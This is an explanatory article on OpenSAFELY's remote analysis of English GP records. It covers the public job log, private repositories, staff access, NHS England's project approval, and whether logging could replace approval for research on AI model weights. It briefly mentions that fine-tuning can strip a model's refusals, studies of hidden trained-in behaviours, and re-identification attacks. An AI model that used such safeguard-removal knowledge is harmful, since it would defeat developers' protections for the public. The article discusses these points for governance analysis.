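# OpenSAFELY's public logging of analysis code, and whether it could replace project approval for research on AI model weights

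## What OpenSAFELY is and the question it raises

OpenSAFELY is open-source software that lets researchers analyse the medical records of tens of millions of people in England without seeing the records. A team at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science builds it, and it runs inside the data centres of the companies that already store the records for family doctors. A researcher writes a program using made-up data, submits it, and gets back tables and graphs. Each time a program runs on the real records, an entry with the researcher's name appears on a public website.

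The website is the unusual part of OpenSAFELY, but it is only one part of the safeguard. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, must also approve every project before any of its code runs on real patient records. Approval before the work and a public log after it do different jobs, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the log without the approval. Research on the inner workings of AI models is one field where that might look attractive.

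### What a GP record holds, and why removing names is not enough

Nearly everyone in England registers with a general practitioner (GP), whose practice keeps a record on each patient. NHS England's patient leaflet *Your GP record* (2016) lists the contents as diagnoses, operations, medicines, allergies, vaccinations, test results, scans, appointment notes, hospital letters, and whether the patient smokes or drinks. Researchers on OpenSAFELY use the coded entries, which the leaflet *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025) says include diagnoses, procedures, medications and test results, among other things. The Oxford team has linked these entries to other data, which by 2020 included hospital admissions, emergency visits, causes of death and who shared a household, according to the Bennett Institute's *What is OpenSAFELY?*.

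The usual protection for data like this is pseudonymisation. UKRI's *Identifiability, anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2019), guidance from Britain's public research funder, lists the steps: removing names and other direct identifiers, giving each person a study number, labelling their records with it, and keeping a key that links the numbers to people. It also warns that removing identifiers will not usually be enough to stop someone with a motive to identify a person, such as curiosity about a celebrity or a former spouse.

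But a medical history can identify the person it belongs to. *Better, Broader, Safer* (Goldacre and Morley, 2022), a review commissioned by the Health Secretary, points out that the approximate date of a treatment, combined with a patient's approximate age and location, will often single one person out. A mother can be identified from her approximate age, her area and the approximate dates of her children's births, all of which other parents at the school gate know. Whoever makes the match can then read everything else in her record. OpenSAFELY's technical description gives the example of a celebrity, whose entire record someone could find by searching for publicly known facts. Pseudonymisation stops analysts from accidentally noticing an acquaintance's record, but according to OpenSAFELY it does very little else.

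This has happened in Australia. In August 2016 the country's health department put online the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, with the identifying details removed. The records ran from 1984 to 2014. Researchers at the University of Melbourne then re-identified patients in the data, according to a lawyers' note that the blogger Dissent reposted in *De-identification of data and privacy* (2018).

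The more of the population a dataset covers, the easier it is to identify someone in it. Suppose a snooper knows three facts about a target and finds exactly one matching record. If the dataset holds one person in twenty, a single match suggests that roughly twenty people in the country fit those facts, so the record has about a 5% chance of being the target's. If the dataset holds everybody, the record must be the target's. A national set of GP records comes close to holding everybody, which is also why it is so useful for research.

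### Trusted research environments and the Five Safes

For years the NHS mostly relied on pseudonymised extracts, which it sent out to universities and other users under contract. Once a copy has left the building, it becomes very hard to know what anyone does with it. A trusted research environment turns this round: the data stays in one secure computing setting, and approved researchers come to it, do their analysis there and take away only results. The Office for National Statistics has handled census data this way for two decades, and Goldacre and Morley urged the NHS to follow. (Ben Goldacre also directs the Bennett Institute, so the review is hardly an outsider's verdict on the model that OpenSAFELY embodies.)

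OpenSAFELY is stricter than most such environments, where researchers still look at real patient data while they write their code. OpenSAFELY's users write their code using dummy data, which is randomly generated but has the same structure as the real records. The software then runs the finished code on the real records without giving users direct access to them. The general term for this is remote execution.

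People who run these environments in Britain tend to describe their safeguards in terms of the Five Safes, a framework that began at the Office for National Statistics. In outline, following the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, the five are:

- Safe people: the researchers have the training and the sense of responsibility to handle confidential data.
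- Safe projects: the work is lawful and makes good use of the data, which for NHS data means a use in the public interest.
- Safe settings: technical controls limit what anyone can reach.
- Safe data: the data gives away as little as possible about who is in it.
- Safe outputs: the results that leave the environment expose nobody.

The Bennett Institute places project approval under "safe projects", and describes OpenSAFELY's controls on projects as much like those elsewhere. It places the public log and the published code under "safe settings", beside the technical barriers. Settings and data are the areas where it claims to improve on the industry standard. So under the institute's own scheme, the log does not decide whether a project should happen.

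### From emergency service to general research

The Oxford team built OpenSAFELY in 2020 on behalf of NHS England to answer urgent questions about COVID-19. It initially covered 24 million people. Its first major study used 17 million records, and University of Oxford (2026) credits that study with shaping the government's advice on who should shield. The study found that existing illnesses alone could not explain the higher death rates among Black and South Asian people. Even in this hurried period, running code on the real data required "permission from the core OpenSAFELY team", according to the Bennett Institute's description from 2020.

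For more than five years the service took only projects with a COVID-19 purpose. In November 2023 the Bennett Institute announced an expansion in *The future of OpenSAFELY* (2023) and promised to open to new applicants as soon as possible in 2024, but applications for other kinds of research did not open until 23 February 2026. They opened as part of a pilot that NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* says will run until 31 March 2027 unless ministers extend it. According to the announcement in the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026), the institute reviews applications for things like completeness and feasibility, and NHS England then chooses which projects to approve.

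By that spring, OpenSAFELY (2026) counted over 200 projects by analysts at 30 organisations. But the service's reach was narrower than these figures suggest. Two companies, TPP and Optum, hold most of England's GP records, and as of January 2026 researchers could not use Optum's share, pending a funding agreement with NHS England.

### Approval, register, log and code

The OpenPREGnosis project can help distinguish four things that loose accounts of OpenSAFELY treat as one. In this project, a University of Manchester team is developing an open method for identifying pregnancies in the records.

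*Project approval* is a decision to let a proposed piece of research go ahead, made before any code runs. NHS England approved OpenPREGnosis after reviewing what the team wanted to find out and why it needed these records.

The *project register* is the public list of approved projects, with their purposes and lead researchers. OpenPREGnosis is number 196 on OpenSAFELY's *Projects*, which had reached number 205 by May 2026. The register shows what researchers have permission to do but doesn't record what they went on to do.

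The *public log* fills that gap. It has an entry for each job request, which is an instruction to run specified code on the real records. On 12 June 2026, OpenSAFELY's jobs website showed two recent requests from OpenPREGnosis, both under the name of the researcher who made them. The first started at 15:24 and failed, and the second started at 17:49 and succeeded. OpenSAFELY's *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes the log as complete for every job request ever run.

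*Published code* is the program itself. A log entry shows that a named person ran something for a named project, but a reader who wants to know what the program did with the records has to read the code. A team can keep its code private during development but must release it when it shares its results, or at the latest within 12 months of running it on real data. OpenSAFELY's overview for general readers includes the line "Every line of code that runs is public", but this can take up to a year to become true.

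Any of the four could exist without the others. According to OpenSAFELY, other trusted research environments publish only a list of projects with permissions, so they have approval and a register but no log or code that outsiders can read. The question for AI is whether a public log and code could replace approval.

### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or alter it. A fairly small amount of further training can remove the refusals that a developer has built in, and the developer has no way to take the copy back.

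Some developers publish their weights regardless. Others keep them in-house and let outsiders send in text and read the reply, which gives researchers little to work with. Some studies require researchers to run their own code on the weights. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model learned a hidden behaviour in training may need to read the numbers it computes as it runs, or change a few of them and see what happens. Finding out the worst a thief could do with a model also requires retraining it as a thief would.

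Developers restrict access to model weights partly because, as with medical records, a leak would do harm. Competitors would get an expensive product, and anyone with a copy could remove the model's safeguards. Some experiments are also dangerous even if the weights never leak, because their output, such as working instructions for an attack, is itself harmful. GP data poses no close equivalent to this second risk.

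### What a gate controls and what a record controls

Remote execution seems to offer a way for outside researchers to study model weights without receiving a copy, as it did for patient records. If a developer ran researchers' code, returned only the results, and published a log of every run, would anyone still need to approve each project first?

Whether a public log could replace approval depends on the risk. One risk is drift, where a researcher gets access for one purpose and uses it for another, which breaks the rule of purpose limitation. Approval is weak against drift because the approver sees only the plan. A log with published code is much stronger because anyone can compare what ran with what the researcher said would run, and OpenSAFELY claims this for its own log. The comparison requires a stated purpose. In OpenSAFELY that comes from the approval process, although in principle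 a researcher could declare a purpose without anyone approving it.

A project can also cause harm when it goes exactly as planned. A study that would stigmatise a small group of patients, or an experiment to find the cheapest way of stripping a model's safeguards, could follow its plan and be logged accurately. Only someone who reads the plan beforehand and has the power to refuse it can stop such a project. Prior review is also needed when the damage would be irreversible, because finding out afterwards does little good.

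The log can at most deter such cases, and its deterrent effect is much harder to judge. People may behave better when they know their runs are public, but presumably only if they expect someone competent to read the log and consequences to follow. Goldacre and Morley found that data analysis environments commonly keep logs and that these are "under-used, or only examined manually". They recommended secure environments with both published logs and quicker access rules for safe users. That would make approval easier, but their design for a trusted research environment still includes permissions for both projects and analysts.

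OpenSAFELY's history cannot show whether public logging could replace project approval. The outside researchers named in its log all went through NHS England's approval first, so even a log with no sign of misuse would not show how people behave when logging is the only safeguard.

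## How an analysis is run and what the public can see

One of the Oxford team's own analyses, whose instructions anyone can read, shows how a run on OpenSAFELY works. It concerns Pharmacy First, an NHS scheme in which pharmacists treat minor illnesses that might otherwise take up a GP appointment. Pharmacies were about to start sending structured data on these consultations to GP records, and the team did not know which codes would appear. According to OpenSAFELY's *Workspace* page for the analysis, the team wanted to explore, among other things, a field called medication status, which should indicate whether a prescription came from a pharmacy or a GP practice.

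### Writing the program on dummy data

An analysis starts with a dataset definition, a short program that specifies which patients to include and what to extract about each of them. Researchers write it in ehrQL (Electronic Health Records Query Language), which the Oxford team designed for the purpose. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, a paper on how the platform's design supports reproducible research, explain that people without deep technical knowledge of ehrQL should be able to read a dataset definition. The same definition works on both TPP's and Optum's databases, although the two companies arrange their data differently.

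Most definitions depend on codelists. GPs record diagnoses and treatments as codes, and a condition such as high blood pressure has many of them, so the researcher has to list the ones that count. The choice can change a study substantially. Nab and colleagues report that when one initiative tried to reproduce published studies of health records, one reproduced sample differed in size from the original by 26%. This was partly because the original paper did not specify its codes for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. OpenSAFELY's users can build and share codelists on a public website, OpenCodelists, which keeps each version and the searches used to build it.

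The software then generates dummy data to match the definition. The researcher writes the rest of the analysis in R, Python or Stata and tests it on this data. A successful test shows little more than that the code runs. Dummy data has no connection to real records, so it doesn't reproduce relationships such as the one between age and illness. Researchers therefore can't use it to judge whether a study is feasible.

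A file called project.yaml lists the steps of the analysis, known as actions, and how they depend on each other. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 23671, an early run of the Pharmacy First analysis, includes the full file. One action extracts the medication-status data and saves it in a file labelled "highly sensitive". Another runs an R script on that file and saves a table of counts labelled "moderately sensitive". Researchers can never open highly sensitive files, but they can view moderately sensitive ones inside the secure environment and ask for their release.

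All of this goes into a repository (a project folder that keeps every past version of its contents) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. According to OpenSAFELY's *GitHub repositories* documentation, GitHub is the only entry point between the secure server and the outside world. Researchers can do everything up to this point before anyone approves their project.

### Running it where the records are

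Once NHS England has approved a project, the project gets its own page on the jobs website, where the team sets up a workspace that ties it to one repository. To run the code, a researcher selects the actions they want and submits a job request. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY Job Server* (2020) describes the website's software as the channel between low-security environments, where people can request jobs, and the high-security ones where jobs run. Each request refers to a single saved version of the code, known as a commit, and the website looks for that version on GitHub. One request failed at this step because the commit was not on the expected branch.

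Inside the record supplier's data centre, a program called the job runner fetches the repository and carries out the actions. Each action runs in a Docker container, which packages the code with the exact versions of the software it needs. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site* documentation, the system creates an empty temporary directory, copies in the files from the repository, and runs the job. It then keeps the output files listed in advance in the pipeline, saves the technical log, and deletes the directory.

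The early Pharmacy First request took more than 18 hours. Four of its five jobs succeeded, including both medication-status steps, but the fifth failed when it ran out of memory at 128 gigabytes. Testing the code on a small dummy dataset would not have revealed this problem.

The data passes through four security levels, each with less identifying detail than the last. All four are inside the supplier's data centre. The table is based on OpenSAFELY's *Security* documentation.

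| Level | What it holds | Who can look at it directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GP records: the identifiable originals, and a pseudonymised copy for OpenSAFELY to query | Originals: the supplier's staff and GP practices. Pseudonymised copy: also a small number of OpenSAFELY developers |
| 2 | Pseudonymised data from elsewhere, such as hospital admissions and deaths | The supplier's staff and a small number of OpenSAFELY developers |
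| 3 | The dataset for a particular study, still pseudonymised and usually organised by patient | The same people as at level 2 |
| 4 | Aggregated results, such as tables and statistical estimates, and technical logs | The same people, plus output checkers and researchers with an approved study and a signed access agreement |

Researchers' programs can reach levels 1 to 3, but researchers themselves see only level 4. The boundary depends partly on labels that the researchers write in project.yaml. A researcher who labelled a file of individual patients' data "moderately sensitive", by accident or deliberately, would be instructing the system to put it in level 4. OpenSAFELY has automatic controls on very large files and certain file types, which would presumably catch some of these cases, and the wrong label would remain in the code for anyone with access to find.

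### Checking what comes out

Researchers view their results in a tool called Airlock. Before they request the release of any files, they have to apply disclosure controls themselves, such as suppressing small numbers, and explain what each file contains. Two checkers then grade every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and a file is released only when both have approved it. The checkers have passed an exam after training from specialists at the University of the West of England. OpenSAFELY reports that most requests have taken less than seven days.

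OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated results to be released. They must not identify a patient, a doctor, a GP practice, a primary care network (a group of practices that work together), or a local authority or any smaller area. Two tables that are harmless separately can still reveal information about a patient when compared. Suppose one table counts 40 people in a region with some disease, and a second table, which leaves out everyone over 95, counts 39. Subtracting one from the other shows that exactly one person over 95 has the disease. OpenSAFELY says small differences between successive outputs are difficult to control, and gives this as one reason why it doesn't publish all preliminary results.

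Results can leave the secure environment without becoming public. They go first to the project's team, who may share them with close collaborators, and NHS England must approve any wider publication. The public can therefore see that a job has run long before seeing its results.

The checking steps that OpenSAFELY describes cover output files, not the code that produced them. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, explains why the code matters too. People who can see the data have little reason to smuggle records out in a regression result, but people who submit code without ever seeing the data have a theoretical incentive to try. Ritchie and colleagues don't consider this much of a practical risk, because it requires transformations with no genuine statistical use, which any check of the code would expose. That safeguard depends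 on someone checking the code. In OpenSAFELY, the most likely person is the co-pilot, an experienced user who helps each outside team and also reviews whether its work fits the stated purpose.

### Why machine learning needs special permission

A trained machine-learning model is harder for a checker to read than a table of counts, and OpenSAFELY doesn't allow researchers to run most kinds without exceptional permission. Its *Permitted Methods Policy*, last updated in October 2025, rules out neural networks, random forests, gradient boosting, support vector machines, clustering algorithms, language models and generative AI, among others. The ban applies even to researchers who don't plan to release the output.

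Ritchie and colleagues describe several problems with checking machine-learning models. These models can have millions of coefficients, whereas a very large statistical model might have a hundred or so, and they are usually stored in files that no human can read. Some also contain pieces of their training data. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training records as part of the model. A random forest consists of many decision trees that sort people into smaller and smaller groups, and a group at the end of a branch may reveal something about everyone in it.

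Even a model that contains no copied records may reveal information about the people in its training data. In a membership attack, someone uses the model to test whether a known person was in that data. If everyone in the data had the same illness, a match would reveal that the person had it too. In a model inversion attack, someone uses the model to reconstruct the training data. Checkers have no agreed standard for how close a reconstruction must be to count as a breach. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that checking these models is still a specialist activity.

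Besides privacy and output checking, OpenSAFELY cites the cost of computing and the need for support from patients and GPs as reasons for the ban. A researcher can ask for an exception, for instance to use a model for matching similar patients, if neither the model's output nor its performance statistics need to leave the platform. The log would record these runs like any others, but OpenSAFELY does not consider that enough, so researchers must have written approval before starting.

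### What a log entry contains

Each row of OpenSAFELY's *Event log* shows a job request's status, project, workspace, researcher, number of jobs, data centre and start time, and links to a page with more detail. A single request can contain hundreds of jobs. One from the University of Bristol in September 2025 contained 896.

The table below shows what an outsider can learn from OpenSAFELY's *Job request* page for number 26291, the successful OpenPREGnosis request of 12 June 2026.

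| Field | Entry for request 26291 | What an outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | A researcher's full name, at the University of Manchester | Who wrote or reviewed the code |
| Workspace | openpregnosis_main | Why the team needed this particular run |
| Backend | TPP | Which records the code used |
| Requested actions | Fourteen names, such as "convert_lmp_episodes" | What each action does |
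| Branch and commit | main, 91e2793 | What the code contains, if the repository is private |
| Pipeline | Too large to display, with a link to GitHub | How the actions fit together, if the repository is private |
| Status and runtime | 14 of 14 jobs succeeded, in 2 hours and 5 minutes | What the results were, and whether any left the secure environment |

The repository was private. In June 2026, OpenSAFELY's *Workspace* page for an earlier part of the same project described the shared repository as "not publicly viewable". An outsider could see that a named person had run fourteen actions on TPP's records for an approved project, and could check on OpenSAFELY's *OpenPREGnosis* page that this person was one of the project's four researchers. They could infer the content of the work only from the names of the actions ("lmp" presumably stands for last menstrual period). They couldn't tell which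 outputs were highly sensitive, because that information is in the pipeline file.

The Pharmacy First analysis was also run on 12 June (number 26290), starting at 13:09 and completing all four jobs, according to OpenSAFELY's *Logs* for the Bennett Institute. When the pipeline is visible, as it is for the earlier request 23671, a reader can see which files hold patient-level data, which hold counts, and which script turns one into the other, which makes it much easier to judge what someone did with the records.

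Even without the code, readers can see patterns of use in the log. One Bennett Institute project, on winter pressures in general practice, made at least eight requests between 8 and 16 June. Nab and colleagues argue that such a public record discourages data dredging, where researchers try one analysis after another until they find something interesting. But a team might equally make repeated requests to fix errors or add a graph, and a reader would need the code to know which.

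### Why the code can be public, and when it is

When analysts can see real data as they write code, their code or comments might contain something about a patient. Staff then have to check all of it by hand before releasing it, which makes sharing every script impractical. OpenSAFELY's users write code using only dummy data, so they have no patient records to copy.

OpenSAFELY concludes it can be "certain" that the code discloses nothing, which is slightly too strong. Researchers look at unreleased results in Airlock and then revise their code, and a careless one could type a figure from an unreleased table into a comment. OpenSAFELY warns users never to put anything in a repository that should not be public, because GitHub keeps deleted files in the project's history. Still, the risk is much smaller than if analysts could see patient records.

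Like the overview for general readers, other descriptions of the platform imply that the public can read the code sooner than its rules require. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), all code "must first be made available online using GitHub" before it runs. Nab and colleagues write of "a public log of every line of code run against the real data, ever". Both statements are literally true only if a private repository counts as "available" or "public".

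Repositories are public by default. A team can ask OpenSAFELY's technical support to make one private, after which only members of OpenSAFELY's GitHub organisation, including other approved researchers, can read it. OpenSAFELY allows this because, for many researchers, coding in public would be "a little like drafting a paper entirely in public".

OpenSAFELY's main description allows no exception to the 12-month deadline for unpublished projects. The GitHub documentation includes the same deadline but also lets teams ask to keep a repository private for another 12 months, with no stated limit on how often they can ask. If OpenSAFELY granted one extension, the public might wait about two years to read code that had already run on patients' records.

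To publish a repository, a researcher requests publication on the jobs website and fills in any missing details, and OpenSAFELY's staff check the page before they open the repository. OpenSAFELY's *Project completion* guidance mentions a prompt for users whose code first ran more than 12 months ago, which suggests that some private repositories don't open on time.

For finished research, the rules seem to work very well. In January 2024, Nab and colleagues found 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers in PubMed, by teams at 11 organisations, and all 59 had shared their code. In medical research generally, fewer than 0.5% of papers do. Many of the paper's authors helped to build the platform, but others can easily check the claim. The figure covers research at the stage where sharing becomes compulsory, so it doesn't show how long code stays private before then or what happens to the code of abandoned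 projects.

The delay matters because, until a private repository opens, only colleagues and staff can check the project's code for drift.

### Staff who can reach the records directly

OpenSAFELY says all activity on the platform is publicly logged, and Nab and colleagues write that code can access the real data only as an action in a project pipeline. This appears to be true for ordinary researchers, but some staff can access the data in other ways, which OpenSAFELY describes in its Data Access Policy.

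Much staff work goes through the normal pipeline. Developers test the platform by running standard pipelines under a project called OpenSAFELY Internal, which also includes the Pharmacy First data exploration, and these runs appear in the public log. If a research team's code keeps failing, developers may change the code, rerun it and look at the patient-level study dataset to find the fault, even if they aren't named researchers on the project.

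Other work requires logging in to the system behind the pipeline. Developers do this routinely to update software and, in exceptional cases, to investigate faults they can't diagnose from outside. Staff who prepare new datasets for researchers sometimes need to log in too. This access extends to pseudonymised patient records, study datasets and unchecked results, but only a few developers, and dataset specialists with specific approval, may query the patient records directly. The policy forbids them to take patient data out. They may also work with the records of patients with a "type 1 opt-out", who have asked their GP not to share their data for purposes beyond their own care. The software excludes these patients from nearly all research projects.

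The Data Access Policy commits OpenSAFELY to logging researchers' operations "in public wherever possible". For staff who work directly on the data, it commits to logging all access and all database operations, but not to making those logs public. What appears to be an older OpenSAFELY policy for developers included a commitment to publish any custom code that staff ran outside the pipelines to check data quality. The Data Access Policy has no such commitment for direct access.

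Any service like this needs a few people who can repair it. They have the deepest access, but the public log does not cover all their work, and outsiders can see less of it than of anyone else's. These documents contain no sign that anyone has abused that access.

### Whether an outsider could detect a missing entry

Request numbers are one way to check for deleted entries, because they run in sequence across all organisations. In late April 2026, OpenSAFELY listed requests 26008 to 26012 with none missing, one from the UK Health Security Agency and the rest from the Bennett Institute. The Bennett Institute's own list for June skips from 26290 to 26292 because 26291 is the Manchester request. If someone deleted an entry, the complete list would have a gap that no organisation's list could fill, and anyone with an older copy of the page could show what used to be there.

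The log also keeps entries that an organisation might prefer to remove, including failures and requests that ran nothing. For example, OpenSAFELY's *Job request* 26282 ran nothing because every action had already finished.

The code version is harder to falsify than the log entry itself. The string of characters after "commit" is a fingerprint that Git, the software GitHub is built on, calculates from the saved files and their history. If someone later replaced the code with a more innocent-looking version, the fingerprint would no longer match the one in the log. Outsiders can check this once the repository is public.

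None of this would reveal a run that never entered the log. The Oxford team builds the software that numbers the requests and displays the entries, so a run that bypassed it would leave no gap in the sequence. A gap wouldn't prove that someone had deleted an entry either, since databases often skip a number when an operation fails halfway. A tamper-evident log would show whether anyone had removed or changed an entry, but it wouldn't reveal a run that was never recorded. To detect one, an outsider would need a separate count from someone else, most obviously TPP, whose data centre runs the analyses. The public log doesn't include such a count.

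## The approvals that OpenSAFELY still requires

Every run in the public log by an outside research team depends on two earlier decisions. The government gave NHS England the legal power to let researchers query GP records, and NHS England then approved the team's project. Ministers have changed the legal power only a few times since 2020, but NHS England has to decide on each new project.

### The legal powers behind the service

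OpenSAFELY began under emergency law. The Health Secretary issued a notice under the Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002 (COPI) that permitted the use of patient records in the response to COVID-19. OpenSAFELY lists projects 1 to 155 as approved under this power. The notice did not require researchers to respect type 1 opt-outs, so these projects could include patients who had registered one.

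In June 2023 the service began operating under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020. A direction is an order from the Health Secretary that NHS England is legally required to follow. Projects numbered above 155 must exclude patients with a type 1 opt-out, but a transitional arrangement let the 97 older projects still running at the changeover finish on the old terms.

Both powers covered only COVID-19. In June 2025 the Health Secretary issued further directions for other subjects, which NHS England's *NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Pilot Directions 2025* (2025) summarises. These directions expire with the pilot on 31 March 2027. COVID-19 projects continue under the older directions.

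The Pilot Directions create a service for "users approved by or on behalf of NHS England". In a paper for NHS England's board, *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025*, its director of privacy, Jackie Gray (2025), lists the published log as one of the software's five privacy features, along with others such as dummy data and output checking. Approval is therefore part of what the law authorises, and the log is a feature of the tool that approved people use. A minister would have to change the directions before NHS England could open the service to everyone and rely on the log to deter misuse.

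The quoted words concern users, but NHS England applies the same rule to their projects. According to its *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*, NHS England or someone acting for it approves every project.

GP practices have much less say over individual projects. They remain legally responsible for their patients' records, but an NHS England notice obliges them to let approved users query those records. Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's GPs, says in its guidance *OpenSAFELY data extraction requirements* that practices have six weeks to review and accept the notice. They accept it by clicking a button in their records software, and one acceptance covers every study. By January 2026, more than 80% of practices had agreed to activate the service, according to the minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight group (OpenSAFELY, 2026).

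### The checks on each project

NHS England now evaluates the user before the project. The table lists the checks for a project under the Pilot Directions. Most come from OpenSAFELY's project application form and its Data Access Agreement, which every user signs.

| Check | What it involves | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's contract | The project lead's organisation needs a data-sharing contract with NHS England | NHS England |
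| Training | Everyone with full access must complete a Safe Researcher Training course | Office for National Statistics or UK Data Service |
| Signed agreement | Each user signs the Data Access Agreement and renews it every three years | Bennett Institute, which approves users |
| Permitted purpose | Research, clinical audit, service evaluation, health surveillance, or evaluation of OpenSAFELY itself; planning, commissioning and public health need special agreement | NHS England, with others for the special cases |
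| Ethics review | Research projects need a favourable review before approval | An ethics committee |
| Completeness and feasibility | The application must be complete and the data able to answer the question | Bennett Institute |
| Advice from GPs | Two GP bodies comment on the application | Profession Advisory Group |
| Advice on data use | Independent advisers and NHS England staff comment on risks | Advisory Group for Data |
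| Decision | The project may or may not go ahead | NHS England |
| Charge | £25,000 a year plus any VAT, with a purchase order before code runs on real data | NHS England |

Reviewers judge the plan for a project, which applicants describe on a form that allows 500 words for the questions, data sources, patients, period, methods and expected outputs. NHS England also asks for a study protocol. The data advisers sometimes found too little detail in applications. In the minutes of their 26 March meeting, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), they noted that one OpenSAFELY form didn't specify exactly which data the team would query, which made it hard to judge whether the data would be good enough.

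OpenSAFELY and NHS England describe the ethics rule differently. OpenSAFELY's *Research Ethics Compliance Policy* allows a researcher's own university committee to review a research project, and requires no review for audits and service evaluations. NHS England's guidance, last edited in May 2026, requires review by a Health Research Authority committee for research and by a local or institutional committee for audits, evaluations and health surveillance. A university researcher who followed OpenSAFELY's policy could therefore fail to meet NHS England's requirements. Teams may apply before their ethics review finishes, but NHS England will not approve a research project without evidence of that review.

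The Profession Advisory Group has one representative from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and one from the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG) Terms of Reference (ToR)* provides for weekly meetings, each with four hours of reading beforehand. An NHS England official chairs the group but has no authority over its advice, which NHS England must publish within a month. Outsiders can therefore read the GPs' reasoning on a project as well as the log of the code it later ran.

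The GP representatives only advise on most projects. For each planning, commissioning or public health project, however, NHS England's *OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service Data Provision Notice* requires agreement from the Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England, and representatives of both GP bodies, so either GP body can block the project. The GPs' power over a project therefore depends on the purpose the applicant chooses on the form.

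Sources seem to differ on whether the data advisers must see every application. Londonwide LMCs tells GPs that NHS England must consult the advisers on every study. But the GP group's terms of reference mention sharing its advice with them "if AGD advice is required", which implies that some applications can go ahead without the AGD's advice.

NHS England breaks the new charge down into £1,431 for the application, £15,000 for a year's use of the environment, and £8,569 for supplying data and administration. NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS) charges* lists the same application fee for any new application for its data. NHS England calls the arrangement interim while it works out what the service costs. The charge doesn't depend on a project's merits or risks, but it could stop a small team from going ahead.

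### Two applications in August 2026

On 11 August the GP representatives supported all four applications they considered. Their written advice, in NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026), shows what this kind of review adds.

The University of Nottingham's application concerned the faecal immunochemical test, which detects traces of blood in stool and helps GPs decide who needs urgent investigation for bowel cancer. The team wanted to use national records to improve a risk score that accounts for factors including ethnicity. The GP representatives pointed out that the order of blood tests and referrals for suspected cancer varies by region, which might explain regional differences in the results. They also asked the team to be open about how it adjusted the score for ethnicity, because people might otherwise mistake an attempt to make care fairer for discrimination.

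The representatives attached one condition. The team had asked to exclude patients who had registered a National Data Opt-Out, a separate choice to refuse the use of their data for research and planning. OpenSAFELY doesn't normally apply this opt-out. The representatives wanted confirmation that the request came from the project's ethics review, and more information if it didn't.

The London Borough of Camden proposed a set of health indicators that public health teams in any local council could reuse. The GP representatives focused on palliative care, where the project aimed to expose inequalities. They explained that a patient with a palliative care code in their record is very probably receiving that care, but a patient without one may be receiving it too, because practices don't always code it.

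The gap between the care that practices record and the care that patients receive may be growing. The payment to GP practices for keeping a register of palliative care patients ended in 2025/26. If practices now record less, the number of codes could fall while the amount of care stays the same. A council that took the codes at face value might then mistake missing records for a shortage of care.

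The obvious codelist for the study leaves out many people with palliative care needs, because the NHS designed it to calculate the payment. The representatives suggested also looking for other signs, such as decisions about resuscitation, limits on treatment, and conversations about where a patient would prefer to die. They also questioned the aim of reducing pressure on emergency care. Some dying patients need to be in hospital, and a few have a code in their record showing that they prefer to be there.

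The public log could not have supplied any of this. Once Camden's code was public, a GP who happened to read the codelist might have spotted the problem, but the council might already have used the figures, and no GP would have been responsible for checking it.

The other two applications drew similar comments. The University of Dundee planned to compare blood-thinning drugs in people with chronic kidney disease, which it defined as two low readings of kidney function at least 90 days apart. The GP representatives said GPs don't diagnose the disease that way. The representatives also advised the University of Bristol not to name practices in a study of vaccines. Some payment targets count patients who refuse a vaccine, so a practice can seem to be failing because of its patients' choices.

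Most of this advice is closer to peer review than to a defence against misuse. It improved four respectable studies, and NHS England could offer it without the power to refuse projects. That power presumably makes applicants more likely to listen, but the August meeting is weak evidence that requiring approval prevents harm.

Camden's choice of purpose also shows the limits of the GPs' power. Camden classed the project as health surveillance, which needs only the GPs' advice. Their representatives welcomed it as a way for local authorities to "inform policy decisions", which sounds at least as much like planning or public health. The BMA and the RCGP could each have blocked the project if it had been classed as either of those. The representatives supported it, so the classification made no practical difference in this case.

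### Applications that reviewers held back

Applications that the reviewers did not readily approve provide better evidence. In March 2026 the University of Manchester applied to extend its methods for identifying pregnancies to research beyond COVID-19. The GP representatives supported the plan, but the data advisers did not support it "at this time". They were concerned that its open-ended scope might let the work expand, and asked NHS England to find out exactly what the team was proposing and whether that matched the protocol and the ethics review. A log can expose drift from a project's stated purpose only if that purpose is narrow enough to exclude some work, and here the reviewers noticed the open-ended scope before anyone relied on it.

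An Oxford study of migrants' health raised a different problem, because other people could use its findings to do harm. The data advisers asked the applicant how it would reduce that risk, and the applicant replied that it would not publish anything too inflammatory. According to NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026), the minutes for 16 April, the advisers did not support this. They suggested that the applicant commit to publishing everything and manage sensitive findings by framing them carefully or consulting the people concerned. If the team had withheld a result, the public log would have shown that the analysis ran, but not that the result was withheld or why.

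Another Oxford study, on unnecessary medical tests, planned dashboards that might show results for individual practices. The GP representatives deferred the application because poor data could make a practice look negligent. NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026), the minutes for 30 June, describes practice-level dashboards as "allowable" if the profession gives them special consideration. This seems to conflict with the Permitted Outputs Policy, which forbids results that identify a practice. The representatives agreed to write a specification for dashboards before reconsidering the application.

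At the same meeting they discussed a Bristol application on which they had already given advice. They had since noticed that it included machine learning, which OpenSAFELY's rules on methods might not allow, and they postponed the question until July. They caught the possible breach before any code ran, but only on their second look at the application.

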